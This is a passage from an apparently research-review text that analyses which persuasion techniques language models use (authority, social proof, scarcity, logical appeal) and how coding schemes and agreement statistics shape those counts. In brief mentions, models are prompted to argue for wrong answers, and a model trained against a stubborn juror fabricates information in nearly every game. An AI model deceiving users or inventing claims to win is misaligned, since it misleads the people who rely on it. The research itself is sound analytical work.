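In the simulated networks, scarcity's share of labels rose when a second persuader joined, from 2.5% to 7.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 3.5% to 9.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The topics stayed the same, which suggests that the use of scarcity doesn't depend only on whether something is in short supply.

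Nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase came from the persuader that argued against the policy statement. This opponent's scarcity share was 11.6 points higher than the supporter's. If the two produced about the same number of labels, the published average of 9.2% implies shares of roughly 15% for the opponent and 3.4% for the supporter. The supporter would then have used scarcity about as often as a lone persuader did. GPT-4.1's opponent also used more scarcity than its supporter, so the increase may depend on which side a model argues rather than on competition itself.

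Opponents of a ban or a new tax can warn that people are about to lose something, or that the decision will be hard to reverse. GPT-5 mini might label such warnings as scarcity. If so, policy debates give people, mostly opponents, more chances to use scarcity than the simple version of the explanation implies. This is a guess, which could be checked by reading the labelled messages.

Models reacted differently to the same role, so the situation doesn't explain everything. As the opponent, GPT-4o relied more on commitment and GPT-4.1 relied more on scarcity, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in much the same way on both sides. The statements, networks and instructions were the same for every model, but each model played both the persuader and everyone else. The differences therefore come from the models, either as persuaders or as audiences.

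Training could influence which persuasion techniques a model uses even where the situation clearly changes them. A model may mention limited availability when it recommends a hotel because booking sites in its training text do so, or because it infers that rooms are limited. Fan and colleagues' counts would be the same either way.

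## What models do in ordinary advice

The models in the previous counts had to persuade a reader or sell something. Most people who use a chatbot want an explanation or advice, and Poungpeth and colleagues counted persuasive techniques in conversations of that kind. They call this "spontaneous persuasion" because nobody had asked the models to persuade. The models mostly explained and reasoned, and neither authority nor social proof was among their six most common techniques.

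### Six thousand simulated conversations

The researchers took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums and turned each post into a one-sentence question. The forums cover marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects. One question was why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Another was whether a service that promotes social media accounts could get a YouTube channel suspended.

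A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing, correcting the other side or telling a personal story. After each reply, it assessed whether the user had the information they wanted, then either ended the conversation or wrote another message. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, each replied under two conditions, once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be persuasive. With 40 questions, this gave 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2).

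The minimal instruction was to "generate the next response AI would make". This differs slightly from ordinary chatbot use because the model is writing a line for a character called AI. It may therefore imitate how AI typically talks in its training text, and its replies could be more formal and more alike than usual.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, also labelled each reply with up to three prominent techniques from Zeng and colleagues' list of 40.

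### Explanations count as persuasion

All but three of the 7,657 replies in the unprompted count contained at least one technique. Logical appeal was used in 68.9% of replies, and framing (presenting the facts in a particular light) in 34.3%.

The first of these figures largely reflects what the labels cover, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The coder's instructions included a sample reply explaining that nicotine patches wean the body off nicotine gradually, by delivering a lower dose without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes. The sample coding labels this passage a logical appeal, yet anyone who asks why patches work would want that explanation. If explaining something step by step counts as a persuasive technique, a helpful reply can hardly avoid using one. The researchers also caution that finding a technique in a message doesn't make the message persuasive.

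A narrower definition gives much more varied results. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) counted a reply as an attempt to persuade if the model advocated a position, argued only one side or used rhetoric to influence what the user believed. A simulated user doubted a claim, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, replied without instructions to persuade. In its first reply, the model argued for harmless factual claims 91% of the time, for harmless opinions 59% of the time and for conspiracy theories 23% of the time. It never argued for claims that nearly everyone would consider harmful. The share of replies that count as persuasion can therefore range from none to nearly all, depending on the definition and the claim.

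The ranking of techniques in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit is more informative than the total. Logical appeal appeared in 82.0% of replies to questions from the forum for simple explanations, 78.0% on marketing and 75.9% on politics. If the four topics supplied equal numbers of replies, the overall figure for logical appeal implies only about 40% on mental health. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of mental health replies and 19.6% of replies overall, which on the same assumption implies an average of about 8% across the other three topics. So the models changed their approach for people in distress, much as the persuaders in the simulated networks switched from authority to warmth when the topic was cultural norms. Each topic had only ten questions, though, and a different ten could have changed these percentages considerably.

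The user's style made much less difference. Models complimented users more when they told a personal story (up 16.4 percentage points) and gave more evidence in answer to factual questions (up 11.8 points), but logical appeal remained the most common technique in all 15 styles.

This uniformity may come partly from the simulation. Simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) were wordier and made fewer accusations than real ones. They were uniformly polite and volunteered everything the assistant needed at the start. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the shopper moved the assistant's success rate by up to 9 points, and the simulation matched some groups of people worse than others.

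Both studies concern customer service, so they apply to advice only by analogy. But if an "argumentative" simulated user is really a polite user who asks one more question, it's no surprise that the replies barely changed. A real person who snaps "who says so?" might well get replies that cite experts more often.

### How often experts and majorities appeared

Poungpeth and colleagues give no rate in their text for expert endorsement, authority endorsement or social proof, but each can have appeared in at most 19.6% of replies. That was the rate for encouragement, the fourth most common technique, and all three ranked below it. The most common techniques were logical appeal and framing, followed by reflective thinking (questions that prompt people to think the matter through), encouragement, evidence-based persuasion and positive emotion appeal. Appeals to what one's group expects (injunctive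 norms) were rare or absent.

That ceiling is far below the 59% for social proof and 45.6% for authority in the twelve-model study. Part of the gap probably arises because coders could name only the three most prominent techniques. If a model cites a health agency in half a sentence of a long reply that also explains a treatment, recasts the problem and encourages the reader, a coder will probably leave the agency out. The judges in the twelve-model study had no such limit, so they could count a passing mention.

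The sample codings may also have lowered the count for authority. The reply about nicotine patches opens by saying that the recommended methods are "backed by science and real-world experience". The sample coding gives this sentence no label, although two more labels were available. A model that follows the example would ignore vague appeals to science elsewhere too. Expert endorsement and authority endorsement are also separate labels, so more than 19.6% of replies could have contained at least one of them, even though neither label alone exceeded that share.

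Gemini's labels also had a precision of only 58.3% when the researchers compared them with two experts' labels on 53 replies, even though they accepted a label if either expert had used it. Errors on this scale would not erase logical appeal's lead of nearly 50 points over encouragement, but they could distort the measured rates of rare techniques. If social proof really appeared in 3% of replies, wrongly labelling another 3% as social proof would double its measured rate.

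The audit is therefore good evidence that models seldom rely mainly on an expert or a majority to support an ordinary answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they mention one.

### The comparison with Reddit

For a human comparison, the researchers collected the ten most upvoted comments on each original post and coded 372 of them. Only 63.4% contained any technique, and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. Even among comments with at least one technique, about 36% contained a logical appeal, roughly half the models' rate.

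The table compares the four techniques for which the text gives enough figures. Some percentages are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Technique | Models, not told to persuade | Reddit comments | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% | – |

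People used negative emotion more than the models did (by 10.3 points), and also non-expert testimony (by 7.8 points), which is usually a story about something that happened to oneself or someone else. People also used threats, which the models never did, and time pressure, which the models rarely or never used.

The models also differed from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeal 9.2 points more than the average for all models, and Qwen3 used positive emotion 11.1 points more. Qwen3's mix of techniques was the closest to that of the Reddit comments, scoring 0.15 on a measure of difference where 0 means identical mixes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.22.

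Poungpeth and colleagues connect the contrast with a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this theory, people change their minds either by weighing arguments or by relying on simpler cues, such as their feelings or what others think. The researchers associate the models' replies with the first route and the Reddit comments more with the second. But these associations describe the text, and people may not read it that way. An orderly explanation can impress a reader who doesn't check its steps, and the appearance of reasoning then works as a cue, as a credential would.

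Upvoted comments may also not represent human advice well. Reddit users vote for what they enjoy or agree with, so a popular comment on a political story may be a joke or an outburst about the politician. The models had to reply to a direct question, often several times in one conversation, whereas the commenters didn't have to answer anything.

How closely models resemble people can depend on which people they are compared with. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to people who wanted emotional support into ten tactics, such as advice, paraphrase and self-disclosure. The three models they tested used the tactics in nearly the same order of frequency as paid writers with a background in psychology, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The correlation between the paid writers and top-rated Reddit replies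 of at least 100 words was only 0.37. Of the Reddit users, 68.2% shared something about themselves, compared with 17.2% of the paid writers.

Those tactics concern empathy, so the figures don't transfer directly to persuasion. But they make it likely that some of the audit's gap between models and "humans" comes from the difference between people who answer a question as a task and people who chat on a forum. The extra non-expert testimony fits this explanation. Forum users often reply because the same thing happened to them, but a chatbot has no past of its own to draw on, and the three models that Gueorguieva and colleagues compared with the paid writers never claimed one.

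### What changed when the models had to persuade

In the other half of the conversations, each model was instructed to write a persuasive response, with the goal of convincing the user that its answer was correct. Logical appeal rose to 77.4% and framing to 52.7%. Reflective thinking, in which the model asks people to think about the question, fell from 21.3% to 3.7%.

The researchers conclude from this that studies of maximally persuasive models bear little resemblance to everyday conversation. Their figures only partly support that, because logical appeal and framing were the two most common techniques under both sets of instructions. The instruction may also have favoured logical appeal, because it began by telling the model that it was "an expert in the field of simplifying complex information", which is close to asking for explanations. A model told to act as a fundraiser or a campaigner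 might have relied on other techniques.

These results are consistent with the twelve-model study, in which social proof ranked first but the judges had no label for reasoning. In the audit, any technique ranked below framing could have appeared in up to 52.7% of the replies written to persuade.

### Advice on changing religion

A small exercise in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* also used Cialdini's principles to classify advice from models that had not been asked to persuade. The main study tested whether models treat conversions between religions evenly. Twenty models answered a user who had belonged to one faith all their life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. The questions covered every pairing of 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism, in both directions, which gave 182 questions and 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from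 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

To check these scores, six people rated 28 of the answers and highlighted the passages that most influenced their ratings. One of the researchers then looked for Cialdini's principles in the highlighted text.

| Principle | Answers (of 28) | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment and consistency | 23 | 82% | 64–92% |
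| Authority | 17 | 61% | 42–76% |
| Social proof | 9 | 32% | 18–51% |
| Liking | 7 | 25% | 13–43% |
| Reciprocity, scarcity, unity | 0 | 0% | 0–12% |

The ranges in the table, calculated from the counts, are wide. In an exact paired test, authority's lead over social proof would be statistically significant only if at least seven of the nine answers with social proof also contained authority. Scarcity appeared in none of the 28 answers, but that doesn't rule out a true rate of one in ten.

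All the shares are probably higher than they would be in typical answers because of how the text was selected. The researchers picked four answers at each of the seven scores, so 16 of the 28 came from the strongly worded ends of the scale (1, 2, 6 and 7). They considered it unusual that Grok 4.20 gave such strong answers more than 20% of the time for every religion. The coder also read only passages that had swayed a rater.

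The question itself makes appeals to consistency likely. A user who mentions a lifelong religion has stated a commitment, and almost any thoughtful answer will relate the new faith to the old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, clearly appealed to consistency when it told a Hindu that joining the Bahá'í Faith would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The category also included suggestions of small first steps, such as reading a sacred text or attending a service, because a small step can lead to a larger one. But a cautious adviser would suggest the same steps so that the person can find out more before deciding.

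Authority was similarly broad, covering references to scholars and documented history as well as advice to talk to religious leaders. Llama 4 Maverick suggested that a Catholic with doubts explore them with "spiritual leaders or mentors". Such advice directs the user to an authority without citing that authority in support of a particular conclusion, although sending a doubting Catholic to a priest probably favours staying in the Church.

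Which principles appeared also depended on the direction of the advice. All seven answers with liking had neutral or encouraging scores, while social proof appeared in discouraging answers too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned another Catholic that "many people romanticize Buddhism", presumably one of the passages behind that answer's social proof label. The sentence presents those people as mistaken, which gives the reader a reason not to follow them. That is close to the opposite of what Cialdini meant by social proof.

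### Whether "many people feel this way" is persuasion

Most of the social proof in the religious answers was gentler. The models told users that their uncertainty was normal, for example that "struggling with faith is a common experience", and the researchers counted this as social proof. Poungpeth and colleagues similarly counted a sample reply in their coder's instructions, which told a smoker that millions of people had been in the same position and that many had managed to quit.

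Researchers who study empathy classify similar sentences differently. Gueorguieva and colleagues list "Everyone has feelings like this" as an example of validation, alongside "You're not overreacting". *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) classifies normalisation as a form of reassurance, and telling someone they are not alone simply as empathic.

Whether a coder counts reassuring mentions of other people as social proof could change the ranking considerably. Each of the six models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested used validation in 89% to 96% of its replies, but they don't report how many of these replies mentioned other people. If a quarter did, and a coder counted them all as social proof, the principle would appear in more than a fifth of replies to people seeking support, which is above the overall rate for encouragement in the audit.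 If the coder counted them as reassurance, the same replies might show almost no social proof.

A reasonable way to decide whether a reply uses social proof is to ask what the other people it mentions are evidence for. Suppose someone fears that their panic before exams is abnormal, and a chatbot replies that many students feel it. The reply may well change the person's mind, but the person isn't taking a shortcut, because the number of students who panic is direct evidence about whether the panic is abnormal. Now suppose the chatbot says that many students take medication for exam nerves, so the person should try it. The number who take it is only indirect evidence that it is safe or that it works, and the person may follow the majority instead of finding out. The second reply fits Cialdini's principle much better than the first.

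By this test, the sample reply to the smoker contains both reassurance and social proof. It offers reassurance by saying that millions of people have been in the same position. The statement that many of them found a way to quit is social proof, because it presents their success as a reason to try again. Under the coder's instructions, both statements receive the same label.

Sometimes the user asks what other people do. One of the audit's mental health questions was whether anyone else delays going to sleep to hold on to the quiet of the night. "Yes, many people do" answers that question directly. If a coder marks it as social proof, the label is little evidence of the model's habits, because the user asked for that information.

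Reassurance can still influence what people do. GPT-5.4 told a Hindu who felt drawn to Sikhism that many people explore spiritually without "betraying" where they came from. This may comfort someone who feels guilty, but it also removes an objection to converting. The person who stays up late may sleep better after hearing that the habit is common, or may stop trying to change it. Labels can't separate these effects, but researchers could do so by showing one group of readers the full answer and another the same answer without the sentence about other people, then asking both groups how they feel and what they intend to do.

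## How the coding scheme decides whether authority comes first

Coders have to make similar decisions about authority, and different studies make them differently. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to replace an old smoke alarm that still seems to work. It gives this four-sentence answer, with an invented agency and an invented figure:

1. According to the Fire Safety Agency, 60% of people who die in house fires had no working alarm.
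2. Fire engineers agree that alarms need replacing every ten years.
3. Most households in your area have already replaced theirs.
4. Dust builds up on the sensor, so an old alarm takes longer to react to smoke.

Whether authority is the main technique here depends almost entirely on the coding scheme.

### One answer under three schemes

A coder using Cialdini's six principles would probably mark the agency's statistic and the engineers' consensus as authority, and the claim about households as social proof. The sentence about dust fits none of the six. Marking the statistic as authority is debatable, because a figure is evidence whoever publishes it. Shi and colleagues count such statistics as authority in the codebook for their student coders, which gives "According to data from Mapping Police Violence" as an example. They also use the phrase as an example of objectivity, but objectivity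 isn't one of the six principles and doesn't compete with authority in their ranking.

The list of 40 techniques has a separate entry for each of the four sentences: Evidence-based Persuasion, Expert Endorsement, Social Proof and Logical Appeal. The statistic might also count as Authority Endorsement because it comes from a trusted source.

Under Aristotle's scheme, whether authority comes first depends on what counts as ethos. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracks people's beliefs during conversations with GPT-5 and uses a model to score each message for ethos, pathos and logos. It limits ethos to the speaker's own credibility and excludes "mentions of other people's expertise as mere support". *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), which compares the arguments that persuade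 models with those that persuade people, includes "reference to authoritative sources" in its definition of ethos. It gives "He is the favorite according to the polls" as an example of logos, so its scheme would probably count the claim about households as logos too.

The table applies each scheme sentence by sentence, although Moore and Chen's teams both labelled whole messages.

| Sentence | Cialdini's six | List of 40 | Moore and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
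|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency statistic | Authority | Evidence-based Persuasion, perhaps Authority Endorsement | Logos | Logos, ethos |
| Expert consensus | Authority | Expert Endorsement | None | Ethos |
| Majority claim | Social proof | Social Proof | Logos or none | Logos |
| Causal argument | None | Logical Appeal | Logos | Logos |
| Most frequent | Authority | No clear leader | Logos | Logos |

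Even the result for Cialdini's principles isn't certain, because a consensus of engineers is also a majority. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues describe social proof as showing that many people have agreed, "including widely admired and well-known individuals". A coder who followed that description could mark the engineers as both authority and social proof, and the two principles would then tie.

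A principle's rank also depends on how broadly researchers define the other principles. Shi and colleagues counted expressions of indignation and calls to action, such as "click here", as commitment. That probably helped commitment rank second in their collection of news, advertisements and phishing emails.

### Where evidence ends and authority begins

One way to separate evidence from authority is to delete the source and see what remains. Without the agency's name, the first sentence about smoke alarms still contains a statistic, although the reader can no longer check where it came from. Without the engineers, the second sentence only asserts that alarms need replacing every ten years, because the engineers' agreement was used in place of evidence.

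Cialdini's six principles don't distinguish reasoning from evidence from appealing to experts. If an answer reasons carefully from five studies, its use of those studies can only be coded as authority, the same category as "doctors say so". Many of the answers that the twelve-model study counted as authority may therefore have relied mainly on data, but we can't tell how many from the published percentages.

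Researchers sometimes combine authority with other techniques in a single prompt. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an "Authority Effect" prompt that instructs a model to write as a respected authority, reason strongly and logically, and refer to "credible-sounding sources, studies, or institutions". A text that followed this prompt would contain authority, evidence and logic under a coding scheme that separates them. If it persuaded someone, we couldn't attribute the success to authority alone.

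The definition also affects conclusions about whether authority works. Moore and colleagues found that higher ethos scores went with less belief change, both in 32 of their own conversations and in 750 from an earlier debate experiment. Their definition mostly excludes citing experts, so the finding is about persuaders who promote their own credibility and doesn't show that citing experts backfires. That reading is a little uncertain, because one of their short examples of ethos, "an ER doctor told me", relies on someone else's expertise.

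Chen and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. By contrast, they found that replies that added ethos to reasoning or emotion succeeded more often than replies without it. The two findings are compatible because one team excluded most references to experts and the other included them.

### The same texts under two schemes

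Most comparisons between schemes also compare different models and tasks. An older study, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by applying two schemes to explanations from the same experiment. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude to argue for wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the explanations with ten strategies the researchers had chosen, and again with the list of 40.

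On commonsense questions, 79% to 90% of explanations presented the wrong answer as better than the alternatives, making this the most common of the ten strategies. With the list of 40 techniques, the most common was logical appeal for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and framing for Claude.

The schemes differed more on a second task, in which the models had to misdescribe how two sentences were logically related. "Reframing the question" appeared in 92% to 95% of explanations under the ten-strategy scheme, but "Framing" appeared in at most 9% under the list of 40. Reframing means changing how the reader interprets the question, while framing means stressing the good or bad side of something.

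With the list of 40, encouragement was the most common technique on this second task, at 40% to 72%. The list defines encouragement as building people's confidence in themselves, which seems out of place in an argument about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 Turbo may have assigned poorly fitting labels because the list had no good ones for this task.

Authority was rare under both schemes. Under the ten-strategy scheme, appeal to authority appeared in 0% to 5% of explanations. Under the list of 40, neither Expert Endorsement nor Authority Endorsement exceeded 4%. The ten-strategy scheme may have counted some citations as "confidence manipulation", which it defines to include citing real or fabricated sources. But the list of 40 has no such category and authority was still rare, so the models probably did cite few sources. This makes sense, since commonsense questions have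 no obvious experts to cite.

### Labels and units

A scheme that allows only one label per text can miss almost all appeals to authority. On ChangeMyView, Chen and colleagues found ethos in about 31% of replies, but only 0.2% used ethos alone. Nearly all the other replies with ethos also contained logos. If the coder had recorded only the dominant mode, most of these replies might have counted as logos.

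The same figures imply that about 97% of the replies contained logos. In the everyday-advice audit, Poungpeth and colleagues found a logical appeal in only 22.6% of Reddit comments. Part of the gap arises because people go to ChangeMyView to argue. Logos was also a much broader category than the audit's logical appeal, covering facts, statistics and examples as well as reasoning. One example of logos supports healthy eating by mentioning the diet of a single very old man. The audit's finding that models use far more logic than people might therefore change considerably under this definition.

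The audit's limit of three labels per reply has a milder effect. It would force a coder to leave out at least one of the techniques in the smoke alarm answer.

The unit of counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model writes ten answers, of which four each contain three sentences that cite authorities and the other six each contain one sentence about what most people do. Authority leads social proof by 12 to 6 if we count sentences, but social proof leads by 6 to 4 if we count answers. Both counts are correct. The sentence count measures how much of the text a technique takes up, and the answer count measures how many readers will see it.

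Very large coding units hide differences between common techniques. Wei and colleagues recorded whether each technique appeared at least once in a whole courtroom game, in which the model presented three arguments of roughly 500 words each. After training against a stubborn juror, nearly every game contained false information, so this measure could hardly rise further even if the model invented more claims per game. They also counted individual fabrications, which avoids the problem.

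### How to measure agreement between coders

Researchers usually check a coding scheme by having two people label the same texts separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of decisions on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. If a technique is rare, two coders who seldom mark it will agree on most texts even if neither can recognise it.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder marked texts at random at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented techniques in 100 answers.

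| | Common technique | Rare technique |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second coder marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither marks it | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Each coder marks the rare technique in 10% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low value is reasonable, because both coders saw the technique in only five of the 15 answers where at least one did.

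Shi and colleagues report raw agreement of 66% to 99% across their categories, but kappas of 0.40 to 0.90. They considered kappa too strict for this kind of coding and preferred another index, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Kappa can fall sharply after only a few disagreements. But a ranking of techniques depends on whether coders recognise each one when it is present, and agreement about the many texts without it is weak evidence that they do.

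Two of Chen's team labelled 100 replies for ethos, pathos and logos, and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Two models, GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, reached 0.817 with each other on the full set of replies, but GPT-5.1's agreement with the two people was lower, at 0.570 and 0.735. The close agreement between the models is not good evidence that their labels are correct, because they may simply label in similar ways.

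### Why the audit reports two kappas

For the everyday-advice audit, two experts labelled 53 model replies using the list of 40 techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues report a micro-averaged kappa of .847 and a macro-averaged kappa of .597. A macro-average is the mean of the kappas for each technique, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one like logical appeal. A micro-average is normally a single kappa calculated from all the yes-or-no decisions pooled together, here up to 2,120 (53 × 40). Common techniques affect it much more because they supply most of the "yes" decisions.

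The two invented techniques in the table have a macro-average of 0.62, the mean of 0.80 and 0.44. Pooling the same 200 coding decisions gives a micro-average of 0.76.

Pooling also gives coders credit for knowing which techniques are common. Suppose two coders never read the replies, and each marks logical appeal in a random 90% of them and expert endorsement in a random 10%. Their kappa is zero for both techniques, so the macro-average is zero as well. But across both techniques each coder says "yes" half the time, so the pooled calculation puts chance agreement at only 50%. They actually agree on 82% of decisions, which gives a micro-average of 0.64.

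The experts in the audit read the replies, and their macro-average kappa of .597 is well above chance. The gap between the two figures suggests that they agreed less about rare techniques than about common ones. Expert endorsement, authority endorsement and social proof were not among the most common, so .597 is probably the better guide to them. The audit doesn't report a kappa for each technique, and some could be well above or below the average.

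With only 53 replies, the kappa for a rare technique is also very unstable. Suppose one expert marks authority endorsement in two replies and the other marks it in only one of them. They agree on 52 of 53 replies, but kappa is 0.66. If each expert marks just one reply, and each marks a different reply, they still agree on 96%, but kappa is slightly below zero.

The experts' initial agreement may have been lower than .597. Poungpeth and colleagues write that the experts discussed and resolved their disagreements, "which resulted in" the two kappas. This wording suggests they calculated the kappas after the discussion.

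Agreement was much higher on 65 Reddit comments, with a macro-average of .906 and a micro-average of .912. The automatic coder was instead more accurate on model replies (98.1%) than on Reddit comments (73.3%). Using the same list for both kinds of text therefore didn't guarantee equally reliable labels, and some of the measured difference between models and people could come from the coder.

### What a fair comparison needs

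A fair test of whether models favour authority would give several models and a group of people the same questions and instructions, and a similar length limit. Neither the twelve-model study nor the audit meets all these conditions.

Coders would then label every sentence using one scheme with separate categories for data, named sources, expert opinion, majority claims and reasoning. A sentence could have several labels, so the agency's statistic would count as both data and a named source. Other researchers could merge these categories to approximate Cialdini's authority or Aristotle's logos, and count by sentence or by answer. They couldn't recover the separate categories from broader labels, because an answer marked only "authority" might have cited a trial result or a celebrity doctor.

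The coders shouldn't know who wrote each text, but they could guess from its style. Poungpeth and colleagues found that bullet points, great length and formal politeness are typical of model replies. Removing the formatting and matching the lengths would help hide the author.

The researchers would also need to report agreement for each category and check enough texts to measure it. If expert endorsement appears in 5% of replies, a sample of 53 contains only two or three examples, while a sample of 600 contains about 30.

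## Whether models copy the habit from human text

The simplest explanation for a chat model's appeals to experts and majorities is that it learned them from human writing. Much human writing mentions no experts, so to test this explanation we need to know which human text a model should resemble and how closely.

### A weighted average over genres

Suppose someone asks a model whether to take vitamin D in winter. The training text contains news stories, encyclopedia entries and forum threads on the subject, and the answer could follow the manner of any of them. According to the imitation hypothesis, the model's rate of authority appeals is an average of the rates in these genres, weighted by how strongly the prompt suggests each one:

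P(authority | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(authority | genre)

The sum runs over all genres. Pretraining gives some reason to expect this result, because the average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A perfectly trained base model would therefore write in each genre, and use each device within it, as often as people do in the same context.

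The table works through two ways of asking the vitamin question, with invented numbers.

| Genre | Authority rate in human text | Weight, formal question | Weight, casual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 60% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Encyclopedia | 70% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Forum | 15% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model's expected rate | – | 56% | 25% |

The sum for the formal question is 0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 70% + 0.2 × 15%, or 56%. The same model would appeal to authority less than half as often for a casual question, and it would have no preference of its own in either case.

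The formula assumes that the prompt affects the use of authority only through the genre. That can't be quite right if genres are broad, since the GPT persuaders in the simulated networks cited authorities far more often on technology policy than on cultural norms. For the assumption to hold, "genre" has to mean something as narrow as "newspaper article about technology policy".

The hypothesis can be true even if models and people use an appeal at different rates when they answer the same question. Poungpeth and colleagues found logical appeals about three times as often in models' replies as in Reddit comments, but the models may have been imitating something other than Reddit. In the example, the model copies every genre perfectly, yet when it answers the formal question it appeals to authority almost four times as often as forum users do.

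However, a model that appealed to authority more often than people do in any genre on the same topic would be evidence against imitation. A different mix of genres couldn't explain that result, because an average can't exceed its largest component. In the example, no prompt could push an imitating model above 70%. Researchers would have to fix their list of genres before they start counting. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could keep narrowing the genres until one had the required rate.

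### What the training text contains

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by topic and format. It used 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, which are close to genres in the sense used here. A large model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained small classifiers on those labels to label the rest.

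Several of these formats make appeals to authority likely. Reporters attribute claims to officials and experts, academic writers cite earlier work, and the "knowledge article" format covers neutral articles from reputable sources or moderated sites like Wikipedia. Product pages and user reviews are natural places for social proof. Human-written scam messages also rely on appeals to authority.

This argument relies on the conventions of each genre. Nobody seems to have published a count of persuasive techniques in a pretraining corpus, so P(authority | genre) in the formula is unknown for every genre on the list.

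Developers also filter their corpora, which changes the mix of topics and kinds of text. Wettig and colleagues examined two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu is a small model that imitates Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational a page is. The DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Both filters increased the share of text about health, politics, history, and science and technology. They also increased the share of academic writing, knowledge articles, tutorials, and question-and-answer forums.

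Filtering the corpus can change a model's answer to the same prompt, because a genre's weight depends on both how common the genre is in the corpus and how well the prompt fits it. Suppose a filter triples the amount of encyclopedia text in the example and halves the amount of forum text. The weights for the casual question go from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. After rescaling to add up to 1, the new weights raise the expected authority rate from 25% to 41%. If the prompt were unmistakably a forum post, with a weight of 0.98 on forums and 0.01 on each of the other genres, the same filter would raise the rate only from 16% to 19%. Filters should therefore matter most when the prompt leaves the genre open, as a bare question to a chatbot often does.

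But the filters also favour tutorials, such as recipes and repair guides, which explain steps without citing anyone. More tutorials in the corpus would fit the results of the everyday-advice audit, in which models mostly explained and reasoned, better than those of the twelve-model study, in which social proof and authority ranked first.

A filter could also change how often authority appears within a genre. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages, matched to a filtered corpus in their mix of topics and formats. The models kept 84% of the filter's average gain on nine benchmarks with FineWeb-Edu's mix, but only 35% with the DCLM filter's mix. The DCLM filter therefore seems to work largely by choosing among pages of the same kind. If pages that resemble GPT-4's answers cite more sources than other pages, the DCLM filter would make appeals to authority more common in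 every genre.

The DCLM filter also complicates the term "human text". People may have written the pages it selects, but it selects them because they resemble a chatbot's answers. A base model trained on them could sound like an assistant even before fine-tuning.

### Essays written with and without a model

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and the other 27 were heavy users. The researchers then used GPT-4o to label the kinds of argument in each essay.

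Essays by heavy users of a model contained more expert opinion and more statistics than essays by people without one. Calculated from the published test statistics, the differences are substantial, at roughly 0.7 standard deviations for expert opinion and 1.2 for statistics.

The paper is inconsistent about the source of this result. The main text attributes the analysis to a separate set of student essays and links expert opinion to the lighter users, while the captions attribute both increases to heavy users in the trial. The captions are probably right, because the tests have 69 degrees of freedom, which implies about 71 essays. That is close to the combined total of 72 for the heavy users and the group without a model.

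Random assignment determined who could use the model but not who relied on it. People with few personal stories about money may have relied on it more, and their essays might have been less personal anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would remove this problem, although the lighter users would dilute any effect.

Even if the model did cause the increase, it could still be imitating human text. The people without a model were writing for a study, and many presumably drew on their own experience. A model asked for an argumentative essay may imitate magazine articles or sample answers from textbooks, which often mention research on income and happiness.

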